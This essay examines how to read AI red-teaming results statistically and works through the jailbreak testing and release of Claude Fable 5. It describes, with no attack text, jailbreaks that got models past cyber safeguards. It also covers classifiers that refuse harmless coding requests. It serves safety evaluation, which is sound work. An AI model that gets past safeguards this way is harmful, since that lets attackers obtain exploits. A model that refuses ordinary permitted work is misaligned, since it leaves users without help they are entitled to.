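A reader who suspects this practice can still learn a little from the clean run, because the developer will make only a limited number of attempts. If the limit is 2,000, a system with a 1% attack success rate produces 299 clean attempts in a row 65% of the time, and a system with a 0.1% rate almost always does. The run therefore shifts the odds toward 0.1% by a factor of 1.5, compared with 15 for a planned test. The run is much better evidence against very weak systems, since the developer would need about 21,000 attempts on average to produce it at a success rate of 2%, and about 92 million at 5%.

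Littlewood and Wright gave the same warning about reactor software. If engineers keep putting a program through tests of 4,603 demands, it will eventually pass one even if they never fix anything, whatever its true failure rate.

Developers can also change the test instead of the system. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the greedy coordinate gradient attack against one of Meta's Llama models under several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and fell to 47% without one. A developer that tried all of these setups and published only the lowest rate would have reported a figure 38 percentage points below the highest without making the system any safer.

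### What a repair changes

A real repair gives the developer a good reason to start a new count. If an attack worked because a filter ignored one language, and the filter now covers that language, the attack's earlier success is no longer direct evidence about the system, though it still has some bearing on what to expect. Littlewood and Wright point out that an early failure may be a sign of poor working practices, an overcomplicated design or a hard problem, and a repair to one fault removes none of these.

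Engineers disagree about how much evidence should carry over from the old version to the new one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, report that the international standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, since small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. They suggest that assessors state how confident they are that the new version is no worse, and base that confidence on how often similar repairs have made systems worse.

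That confidence has to be very high to be useful. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system with a known failure rate a and an assessor who is sure with probability c that the new one is at least as good. In the worst case, the new system fails at rate a if the assessor is right and every time if not, so its expected failure rate before any testing is

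c × a + (1 − c).

If the old system failed once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% sure of the repair, the worst-case chance of failure on each demand is about 10%. If the assessor is 99% sure, it is about 1.1%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the repair went wrong, which the old system's good record doesn't reduce. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, but it shows why the new version needs its own tests.

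Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor who uses beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly better. Suppose attacks on the old version succeeded either 10% or 0.1% of the time, with equal probability, and the repair would reduce a 10% rate to 1%. After 299 clean attempts on the new version, an assessor still considering only 10% and 0.1% will practically rule out the higher rate and expect a rate of 0.10%. The correct expectation is 0.16%, because the repair also makes a weak system harder to detect, and one with a 1% rate could have passed the test.

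The choice of attacks for the retest matters even more. Suppose a red team tries 500 attacks, five of them work, and the developer adds a filter that blocks those five. If the team repeats the same 500, all of them will fail whether the filter recognizes the idea behind the five attacks or only their wording. The team therefore can't use the rule of three to put the success rate for new attacks below 0.6%. 500 new attacks that all failed would be strong evidence that the success rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% this would happen less than 1% of the time.

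Repeating old attacks is still useful because it shows whether an old fault has returned. Software engineers call this regression testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes regression tests on every jailbreak from earlier testing periods and a new wave of red-teaming by the company's latest automated attackers. Only the new wave can show much about attacks the developer has not already seen.

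New test material can also show that a change improved a model in one way but made it worse in another. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI says it added training data where earlier models had been weak at deciding which biology requests to refuse. It then tested the model on prompts from several sources, including synthetic ones held out from training. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the most severe requests, up from 4.2%. These figures are for the model without the monitoring systems around it.

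### How a test wears out

When a developer chooses among repairs by their test scores, the test becomes less informative, much as it would if the developer copied the test attacks into a filter. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. They normally set aside some of their data as a holdout, train a model on the rest, and use the holdout to test the model on cases that were not in its training data. If they then change the model because of its holdout score and check it on the same holdout, the new score is no longer an independent test of the model.

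Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and combined 500 of them. The model appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets of data.

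Even though the analyst had used the holdout only to check individual measurements, the checks let through measurements that happened to match the holdout's labels. A correlation of about 0.015 would be negligible in one measurement, but 500 independent measurements with correlations of that size are enough to produce an apparent accuracy of 63%.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that answers the analyst's questions, such as how accurate a model is, without giving the analyst direct access to the holdout. If the answers from the training data and the holdout differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. The method comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing much about any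 one person in the data. The holdout stays valid for a number of questions that grows exponentially with the holdout's size, provided that the number of times the program detects overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size.

In the experiment, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from fitting the holdout, and when Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the measurements weakly informative, the analyst still found a good model. But red teams would have trouble using Thresholdout. The experiment's threshold allowed answers to be off by four percentage points, which would hide the difference between success rates of 1% and 0.1%. A narrower threshold needs more data, but Beyer and colleagues found that common jailbreak collections contain only 100 to 500 prompts, many of them repetitive. The guarantee also assumes that the cases are independent random draws, which an expert's adaptive attacks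 are not.

A simpler method that suits safety tests better is to tell the developer as little as possible. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a companion paper by the same researchers, proves that if everything an analyst has learned from a holdout fits into k bits, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^k. The limit is tighter for a hidden test that reports only "passed" or "failed". A developer that retests after every failure has only ever been told "failed", so it cannot have fitted its next version to the contents of the test. If a system with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing one test, the chance that at least one of five such versions passes is at most 25%. Requiring 459 clean attempts per test instead of 299 would bring this limit back to 5%. The limit no longer applies if the developer learns which attacks worked,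 because the developer can then block exactly those attacks.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

The best-documented case of developers testing several versions and publishing one concerns rankings of capability rather than safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare two anonymous replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by scores based on these votes, and developers advertise high rankings.

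In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's comparisons from January to March 2025. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate ranking for image tasks. The site did not require developers to publish these scores. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then published one model, which took second place. The researchers acknowledge that most of them worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

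The paper gives two estimates of how much this practice raises a score, and they don't agree. One is about 100 points for ten variants, and the other is about 50 points for 20. Both come from simulations, in which the gain depends on how much the variants' scores vary. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would therefore require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require about 27.

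LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes produce a gain of about 11 points, which shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. The response adds that any larger gain must come from a model that really is better, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

In a small experiment on the site, Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. LMArena replies that the margins of error for the identical pair overlap, so there is no sign of a real difference. That is correct, but a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck.

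The two sides are partly talking about different things. Part of the gain from choosing the best variant is luck, which new votes remove. The rest reflects real differences in what Arena's users like. New votes will confirm these differences, but they won't show whether the variant is better in general. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then added the publicly available version to the ranking as well.

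Arena has since partly changed its rules. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time per developer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. But Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after release. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its full release must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. The new votes correct for lucky scores in private testing, although readers still can't see how many variants the developer tried.

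Nobody automatically collects new data for a safety test after the release. If a developer put 27 versions through the 299-attempt test and attacks succeeded against each version 1% of the time, there would be a 75% chance that at least one version passed. That lucky result would stand unless someone tested the version again.

### Discovery tests and confirmation tests

Red-teaming is meant to find and fix faults, which gives developers a good answer to the complaint that they keep testing until they pass. In the reactor case, the regulator required both the repair and the second test. In an account of its work with AISI, OpenAI says it gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others separately. An attack that works under those conditions is useful to the engineers, but it does not show how secure the finished product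 is. If developers had to count every such attack against the system they eventually release, they would have a reason to search less thoroughly.

The critics are also right that a clean result from this process is weak evidence if the developer chose when the process ended and fitted its repairs to the same attacks. Separating two kinds of test can meet both concerns. In a discovery test, the red team may stop, restart, change its methods and tell the developer everything it learns. The developer then stops changing the system and submits it to a confirmation test, whose length and passing standard were fixed beforehand and whose attacks played no part in the repairs. It publishes the result, whatever it is. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends the same division for science in general, with one set of data for generating hypotheses and another for confirming them before publication.

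This keeps the history of repairs from affecting the error rate. A system with a 1% success rate passes a new 299-attempt test 5% of the time, whether the discovery tests produced ten successes or 10,000. In a related proposal for jailbreak research, Beyer and colleagues want new collections of prompts to come with separate development and test sets.

If a system fails its confirmation test, the developer can use what the test revealed to repair it, but those attacks then belong to discovery, and the next version must be tested with new ones. The developer must also disclose the failed test, since otherwise it could keep running confirmation tests until it passed one. A regulator can allow any number of further tests by requiring more clean attempts in each. If it requires 368 in the first test, 437 in the second and 505 in the third, a system that fails on 1% of attempts has at most a 2.5%,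 1.25% and 0.625% chance of passing each one. If the regulator keeps halving the chance in this way, the total chance that such a system ever passes never exceeds 5%, and each test is only about 69 attempts longer than the one before.

Finding new attacks takes the most effort. Almost any system will pass a confirmation test run by weaker attackers than those who found the original faults, and few experts can do this work at the highest level. Developers are also reluctant to leave a fault alone once they know about it. OpenAI's plan for Astra included a program to investigate and address new findings from the latest wave of red-teaming. That is responsible, but if the findings lead to repairs, the wave was a discovery test, and the repaired system still lacks a confirmation test.

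The Decoder reports that earlier in the year AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, and that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not verify how effective the final safeguards were because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI had deployed.

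## A worked case, the release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after testers had found no universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model because researchers had found a way past those safeguards. Anthropic published its test results in some detail, so readers can compare them with what happened after the release.

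Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release covers two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5, for the general public, has extra safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block exchanges that look like dangerous cyber tasks. Without safeguards, the model wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software fault) in 88.4% of trials on faults in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. The card's summary concludes that breaking Fable 5's safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

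### Which safeguards each test attacked

Anthropic counts both universal jailbreaks and task-specific ones, which unblock a single cyber task. Two of the tests were bug bounties, which reward outsiders for the weaknesses they find.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
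| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5.4% of tasks completed |
| AISI | Final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, parts of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks, nothing universal |
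| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one task | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful request answered |

In the largest test, a public bounty, participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the probe screens the traffic first and the classifier decides only on what the probe flags. Anything the probe misses therefore gets past both, and the probe is the safeguard that differed between the two models.

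Anthropic lists this difference among its caveats. It adds that participants could not rewind a conversation after a block and had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

The private bounty did cover Fable 5, but it was much smaller. In the public bounty, about one attempt in 50,000 succeeded. At that rate, if a private submission is comparable to a public attempt, there is a 96% chance that 2,000 submissions would all fail. The chance would still be 67% if Fable 5 were ten times as easy to break, so the private result does little to confirm that the two sets of safeguards are equally strong.

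Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8 with those models' usual safeguards. These results are a useful positive control, since they rule out a weak attacker or impossible tasks as the explanation for the 5.4% success rate on Fable 5. How much a persistent attacker could gain by repeating a task depends on how the successes are distributed. If every run had a 5.4% chance of success, someone who repeated a task 13 times would probably succeed at least once. Repetition would not help if the attacker always succeeded on a few easy tasks and never on the rest. Anthropic attributes the successes on Fable 5 partly to the simplicity of some tasks, which suggests that they are concentrated in those tasks, but it gives no breakdown.

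Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of the safeguards, then took five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. Anthropic's changes had increased the resources the attack needed but had not stopped it.

### What a thousand hours allow

Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of attack. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without one give a 95% upper bound of about 3 per 1,000 hours. The public can spend far more time than that on a released model. If 2,500 people each spent 40 hours attacking it, they would spend 100,000 hours in total and, at the upper-bound rate, find about 300 universal jailbreaks.

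| True rate of universal jailbreaks | Chance of none in 1,000 hours | Expected number in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per 1,000 hours | 5% | 300 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 37% | 100 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 90% | 10 |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 99% | 1 |

The bounty's result is only 2.7 times as probable at a rate of one jailbreak per 100,000 hours as at one per 1,000, although the higher rate gives a hundred times as many expected jailbreaks under public attack. Many of the 300 could be the same jailbreak found repeatedly, and Anthropic would presumably repair the safeguards after the first one became public, but an attacker needs only one. To lower the upper bound to one per 100,000 hours, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a success, which is a year of full-time work for roughly 150 people.

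For task-specific jailbreaks, the two successes in 1,000 hours suggest about 200 in 100,000 hours, with an upper bound of about 630.

These calculations treat every hour as equally productive, which is doubtful. If 500 people had contributed two hours each, the bounty would have provided no evidence of what one expert can do in a second week. The card does not give the number of participants, and the hours are a rough estimate. At 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, participants made one attempt every 36 seconds on average, so many attempts were probably small steps in longer efforts. Counting each attempt as an independent trial would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, which is far too reassuring.

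Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand top red-team experts for "several days of continuous attack", which is a weaker claim than the bounty result might suggest. If such experts needed 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours of equally skilled work would be about one in 22,000. So either the safeguards are much better than Anthropic expects, or an hour of bounty work is much less effective than an hour of work by a top team.

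### The AI Security Institute's interim result

AISI's test suggests that skill made a large difference. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In about two more days, they extended the jailbreak to longer tasks that involve using tools, and sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. They could not yet reliably get it to complete a whole task, and they were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

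The unnamed partner had also tested the final safeguards with single requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful ones. The partner used 30 jailbreaks that were already public, while AISI's team developed its own. The partner's result is therefore evidence about known attacks, and AISI's result shows that it implied little about new ones.

AISI did not report a universal jailbreak. But its first jailbreak might have met FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold, which did not require the model to complete long tasks. AISI's statement does not give the share of requests that the jailbreak unblocked.

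AISI warned that these were interim results from a "compressed testing window" and that it had to adapt its methods substantially for long tasks. For these reasons, it said that the time and effort it spent did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness and were not directly comparable with its tests of other systems. Critics therefore cannot conclude that Fable 5 was weaker than a system that took AISI longer to break, nor can Anthropic cite the fact that the team had not finished after two days as evidence that it was stronger.

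The published result is a censored observation, because the card came out before AISI had finished. The team was still making progress, so its chance of success in the following days may well have been higher than a constant rate would suggest. Anthropic acknowledges in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that sustained work with outside teams uncovers more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations do.

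Anthropic deserves credit for publishing AISI's findings alongside the more favorable tests. Its summary is less helpful, because the phrase "extremely difficult" may be accurate for a universal jailbreak but is hard to reconcile with the answers AISI obtained within hours.

### The suspension and the repair

Soon after the release, people disagreed over what counted as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

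Amazon researchers reported a method that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

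Anthropic argues that the finding was minor. It confirmed in tests that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own older Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the method allowed only routine defensive work, which the safeguards had blocked as a precaution. The company blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls this a safety margin.

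*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. This concern did not depend on the particular vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The model behind the safeguards was far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8, and on 12 June officials may not have known whether the method could be extended.

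Anthropic notes that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. If an official considered leaving a dangerously breakable model online 50 times as bad as suspending a sound one, suspension would be justified whenever the probability of a dangerous weakness exceeded about 2%.

Other news may have affected the officials' judgment. *The Once and Future Fable 4* reports that a claim emerged on 11 June that Mythos had broken into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours. It attributes the claim to a series of misunderstandings but treats the underlying result as important.

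The later investigation favored Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding. Anthropic reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The suspension also hurt people who use such models to protect software. Willison (2026) endorses security expert Kate Moussouris's criticism that the controls harmed US cyber defense, and considers it absurd to treat this work, which is ordinary for a coding model, as a dangerous jailbreak.

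Both sides have a reasonable case. An official could cite the stakes and what was still unknown to justify a short suspension, even if later evidence showed that the specific finding gave attackers almost nothing new.

Anthropic also fixed the weakness by training a classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure comes from retesting a known attack, so it does not measure resistance to new attacks or the share of all attacks that Fable 5's safeguards stop.

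The repair made the model less useful for some legitimate work, because the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had already said at launch that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. SC Media quotes a security researcher at IBM who complained that the model would refuse even to read a blog post. A classifier that blocked everything would pass any test for jailbreaks, so readers need the rate of false alarms as well as the number of successful attacks.

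### Whether the finding contradicts the null result

The Amazon finding does not contradict the null result, because the tests had found no universal jailbreak and the Amazon method was not universal. The card had also reported narrower successes and warned that the classifiers were not perfectly robust.

Readers should have expected a narrow bypass soon after the release. The public bounty had produced task-specific jailbreaks at a rate of about two per 1,000 hours. If outsiders spent 1,500 hours attacking Fable 5 during its first three days, the same rate would give a 95% chance of at least one. Since a narrow bypass was so likely even if universal jailbreaks were very rare, finding one should change the odds of a universal jailbreak only slightly.

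The finding does contradict a stronger conclusion some readers may have drawn, that nobody could get past the safeguards. AISI's result had ruled out that conclusion before the release.

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The model had been released three weeks earlier, but the public had been able to attack it for only about three days. Experts continued to test it during the suspension, which provided some evidence, but counting all three weeks as public exposure would greatly exaggerate the evidence. FAR.AI added evidence from a separate search in July, which also found no universal jailbreak.

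### From "universal" to "critical"

After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade combines scores for four properties:

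- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Adding the scores gives a provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of its other properties. The gain depends on which tools already exist, so a jailbreak that reveals a well-known vulnerability may score zero today, even if the same output would have been dangerous before anyone knew of the vulnerability.

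If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is correct, the capability gain was probably zero. Measuring capability gain is a sensible way to judge practical harm, but Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute and uses it to grade its own models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, uses the scale in its main claim about jailbreaks. It reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, and adds that this remains true for Fable 5. In June, the corresponding claim for Fable 5 was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

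The September claim is generally easier to meet. The card's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, and it works on a model that greatly increases an attacker's abilities. A universal jailbreak that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores zero for discoverability, so it may not count as critical. The new standard could be stricter in unusual cases, because graders may raise the level of a narrow jailbreak if, for example, it reveals a serious unknown vulnerability in widely used software.

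This difference can greatly weaken the evidence from a null result. In the earlier example, the search's null result shifted the odds by a factor of nine. If a third of the universal jailbreaks that search finds are critical, a report of no critical jailbreak would be true of 70% of unsafe systems and 97% of acceptable ones, so it would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.4.

Anthropic had an independent reason to adopt a scale that measures harm, so the change in wording is not evidence that someone had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But readers cannot infer from the September claim that the June claim was still true.

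One outside test of Fable 5.1 does use the earlier criterion. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing the model and found no universal jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks are found at a constant rate, the upper bound on that rate is about 40 per 1,000 hours, more than 13 times the bound from the public bounty in June.

The number of narrower successes in that test also depends on how they are defined. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, and Anthropic discounted all of them after reviewing the transcripts. It judged that one involved only permitted work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allowed individually. In four of those ten, the testers obtained a working exploit, but only with a less capable model supplying critical steps. The total is 11 if every reported break counts, four if any working exploit counts, and zero if Fable 5.1 must produce the exploit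 alone.

The June bounty had already required the tested model to do all the key intellectual work, so Anthropic did not invent the strictest of these standards after seeing the results. An attacker, however, mainly cares whether access to Fable 5.1 made the exploit easier to obtain. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, and giving those models the same four tasks would test this directly.

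Anthropic had also changed which behavior it wanted to block. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searches in compiled programs, so much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do was no longer a violation. After such a change, the number of jailbreaks could fall because of the new policy, even if the safeguards were no harder to bypass.

Changes to the automated test caused less difficulty. Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, updated the program that checks for cheating and ran the test eight times per model. It then repeated the test on Fable 5 and found the two models comparably robust. That comparison is fair because Anthropic used the revised test for both, but neither result is directly comparable with the 5.4% from June.

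Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards "strong", but that word does not specify what would have counted as a failure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, similarly asks what result in the system card's tests of biological capabilities would have crossed the next risk threshold. Comparing the safeguards of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 fairly would require results for all three under the same definition of a universal jailbreak and the same policy on which tasks to block.

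## What a red-team report has to disclose

Readers of Anthropic's September report on Fable 5.1 could not tell whether the company's June claim about universal jailbreaks still held, because the company had changed the criterion, though one more sentence would have made that clear. The other distortions described so far also come from missing facts, most of which the developer already knows. The table lists these facts and who needs them.

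| What the report should state | Does a Bayesian need it? | Does a frequentist need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every campaign or independent attempt, with its result | Yes | Yes |
| What counted as a success | Yes | Yes |
| When the developer fixed that criterion | Only if the report gives too little detail to apply a different one | Yes |
| The planned stopping rule | Only if the report gives a verdict without the full record | Yes |
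| Why the search actually stopped | Yes, to rule out informative stopping | Yes |
| The version tested and the safeguards switched on | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier failed tests | Yes | Yes |
| How often the search succeeds against systems known to be unsafe | Yes | Yes |
| How often it succeeds against acceptable systems | Yes | Only to learn how often the test fails good systems |

The two schools differ most clearly over the planned stopping rule, which a Bayesian with a complete record can ignore if the rule was uninformative. They also differ over whether it matters when the developer set its threshold for a universal jailbreak. If the developer reports that its best attack unblocked 70% of the requests, a Bayesian can use that figure whatever the threshold was. A frequentist also needs to know whether the developer could have moved the threshold after seeing the result, since that would give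 an unsafe system more ways to pass.

Bayesians and frequentists both need to know about earlier failed tests. If the same version failed before, the failure belongs in the record. If the developer has since repaired the system, Bayesians take the failure into account when choosing a prior. Frequentists need the number of failed confirmation tests to calculate the chance that an unsafe system would eventually have passed one.

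The last two rows give the rates q₁ and q₀. A frequentist who knows that a search succeeds against 60% of unsafe systems can conclude that 40% would pass. A Bayesian also needs q₀, because the likelihood ratio depends on both rates.

A report can include most of these facts in a few lines without describing any attack. For example, it might state that six teams each had 80 hours to attack build 14 with every safeguard on. A week before the test, the developer had defined success as unblocking 30 of 40 listed requests. All six teams used their full time and failed. Builds 12 and 13 had failed the same test. A comparable team, given 80 hours per system, had broken four of five systems that the developer had deliberately weakened.

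Five weakened systems are too few to estimate q₁ precisely. The observed rate is 80%, but the 95% lower confidence bound is 34%. If the six teams worked independently, the chance that all of them would fail against an unsafe system is less than 0.01% at a rate of 80%, but 8% at a rate of 34%. Testing the search on more known-unsafe systems could therefore be more useful than hiring a seventh team.

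### Does advance registration change results?

A developer can write such a report after the test, but readers then have to trust its account of when it fixed the criterion and how many tests it began. Registration reduces the need for this trust, because researchers record their plan with an outside body before they collect data, and others can later compare the plan with the report. Medicine and psychology provide some evidence on whether registration changes what researchers report.

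Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

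Registration required the later researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. The exact number depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their pre-registered main outcome.

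Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, and they considered several other explanations. Later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Unpublished failures were unlikely to explain the decline, because trials of this size are nearly always published and hiding failures would have made the later results look better. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Because registration and the later period coincide exactly, these 55 trials cannot separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000.

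Psychology has a stronger form of registration, the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

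Part of this gap may come from differences between the studies. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) note in *Preregistration in practice* that the ordinary articles all contained the phrase "test the hypothesis". These articles also were not matched to the Registered Reports by topic. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports when they doubt the hypothesis. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary articles and still found that fewer hypotheses were supported in the Registered Reports, but could not establish the cause.

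Most scientists think that parapsychological effects do not exist, so the field offers an unusual check on selection. Tests of a nonexistent effect should be significant about 5% of the time. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers on extrasensory perception and related claims, found that 8.4% of the tests in Registered Reports were significant and 28.4% of those in the other papers. If the effects do not exist, selection probably produced much of the 28.4%.

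Registration without a commitment to publish has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and did not find a lower share of positive results among the registered studies. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered cancer trials favored the new drug as often as unregistered ones. Researchers also depart from their plans. *The Uptake of Preregistration* examined 134 registered sports science articles that stated a hypothesis. For 80 of them, the registered plan contained no hypothesis, and for another 13 it contained a different one.

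Unlike most researchers, a developer who red-teams a model hopes for a null result. If registration works as it seems to in Registered Reports, it should make null results less common in red-teaming. The evidence suggests that filing a plan will achieve little unless the developer also commits to publishing the result and someone compares it with the plan.

### Current proposals

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and type of harm. The fields include what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and successes, the number of replies per prompt, the rates q₁ and q₀, and the strongest claim the results support. Kaur says laboratories already have the necessary data. That seems optimistic for q₀, which Kaur also describes as harder to estimate than q₁.

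In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. No disclosure described how strongly the trials depended on one another. The disclosures date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review does not cover later reports such as the Fable cards.

Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows why the unit matters. The model gave a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had drawn five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of them were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful replies, the rate per reply was between 0.2% and 1.2%. The rate per reply is the one that matters in use, because users receive replies.

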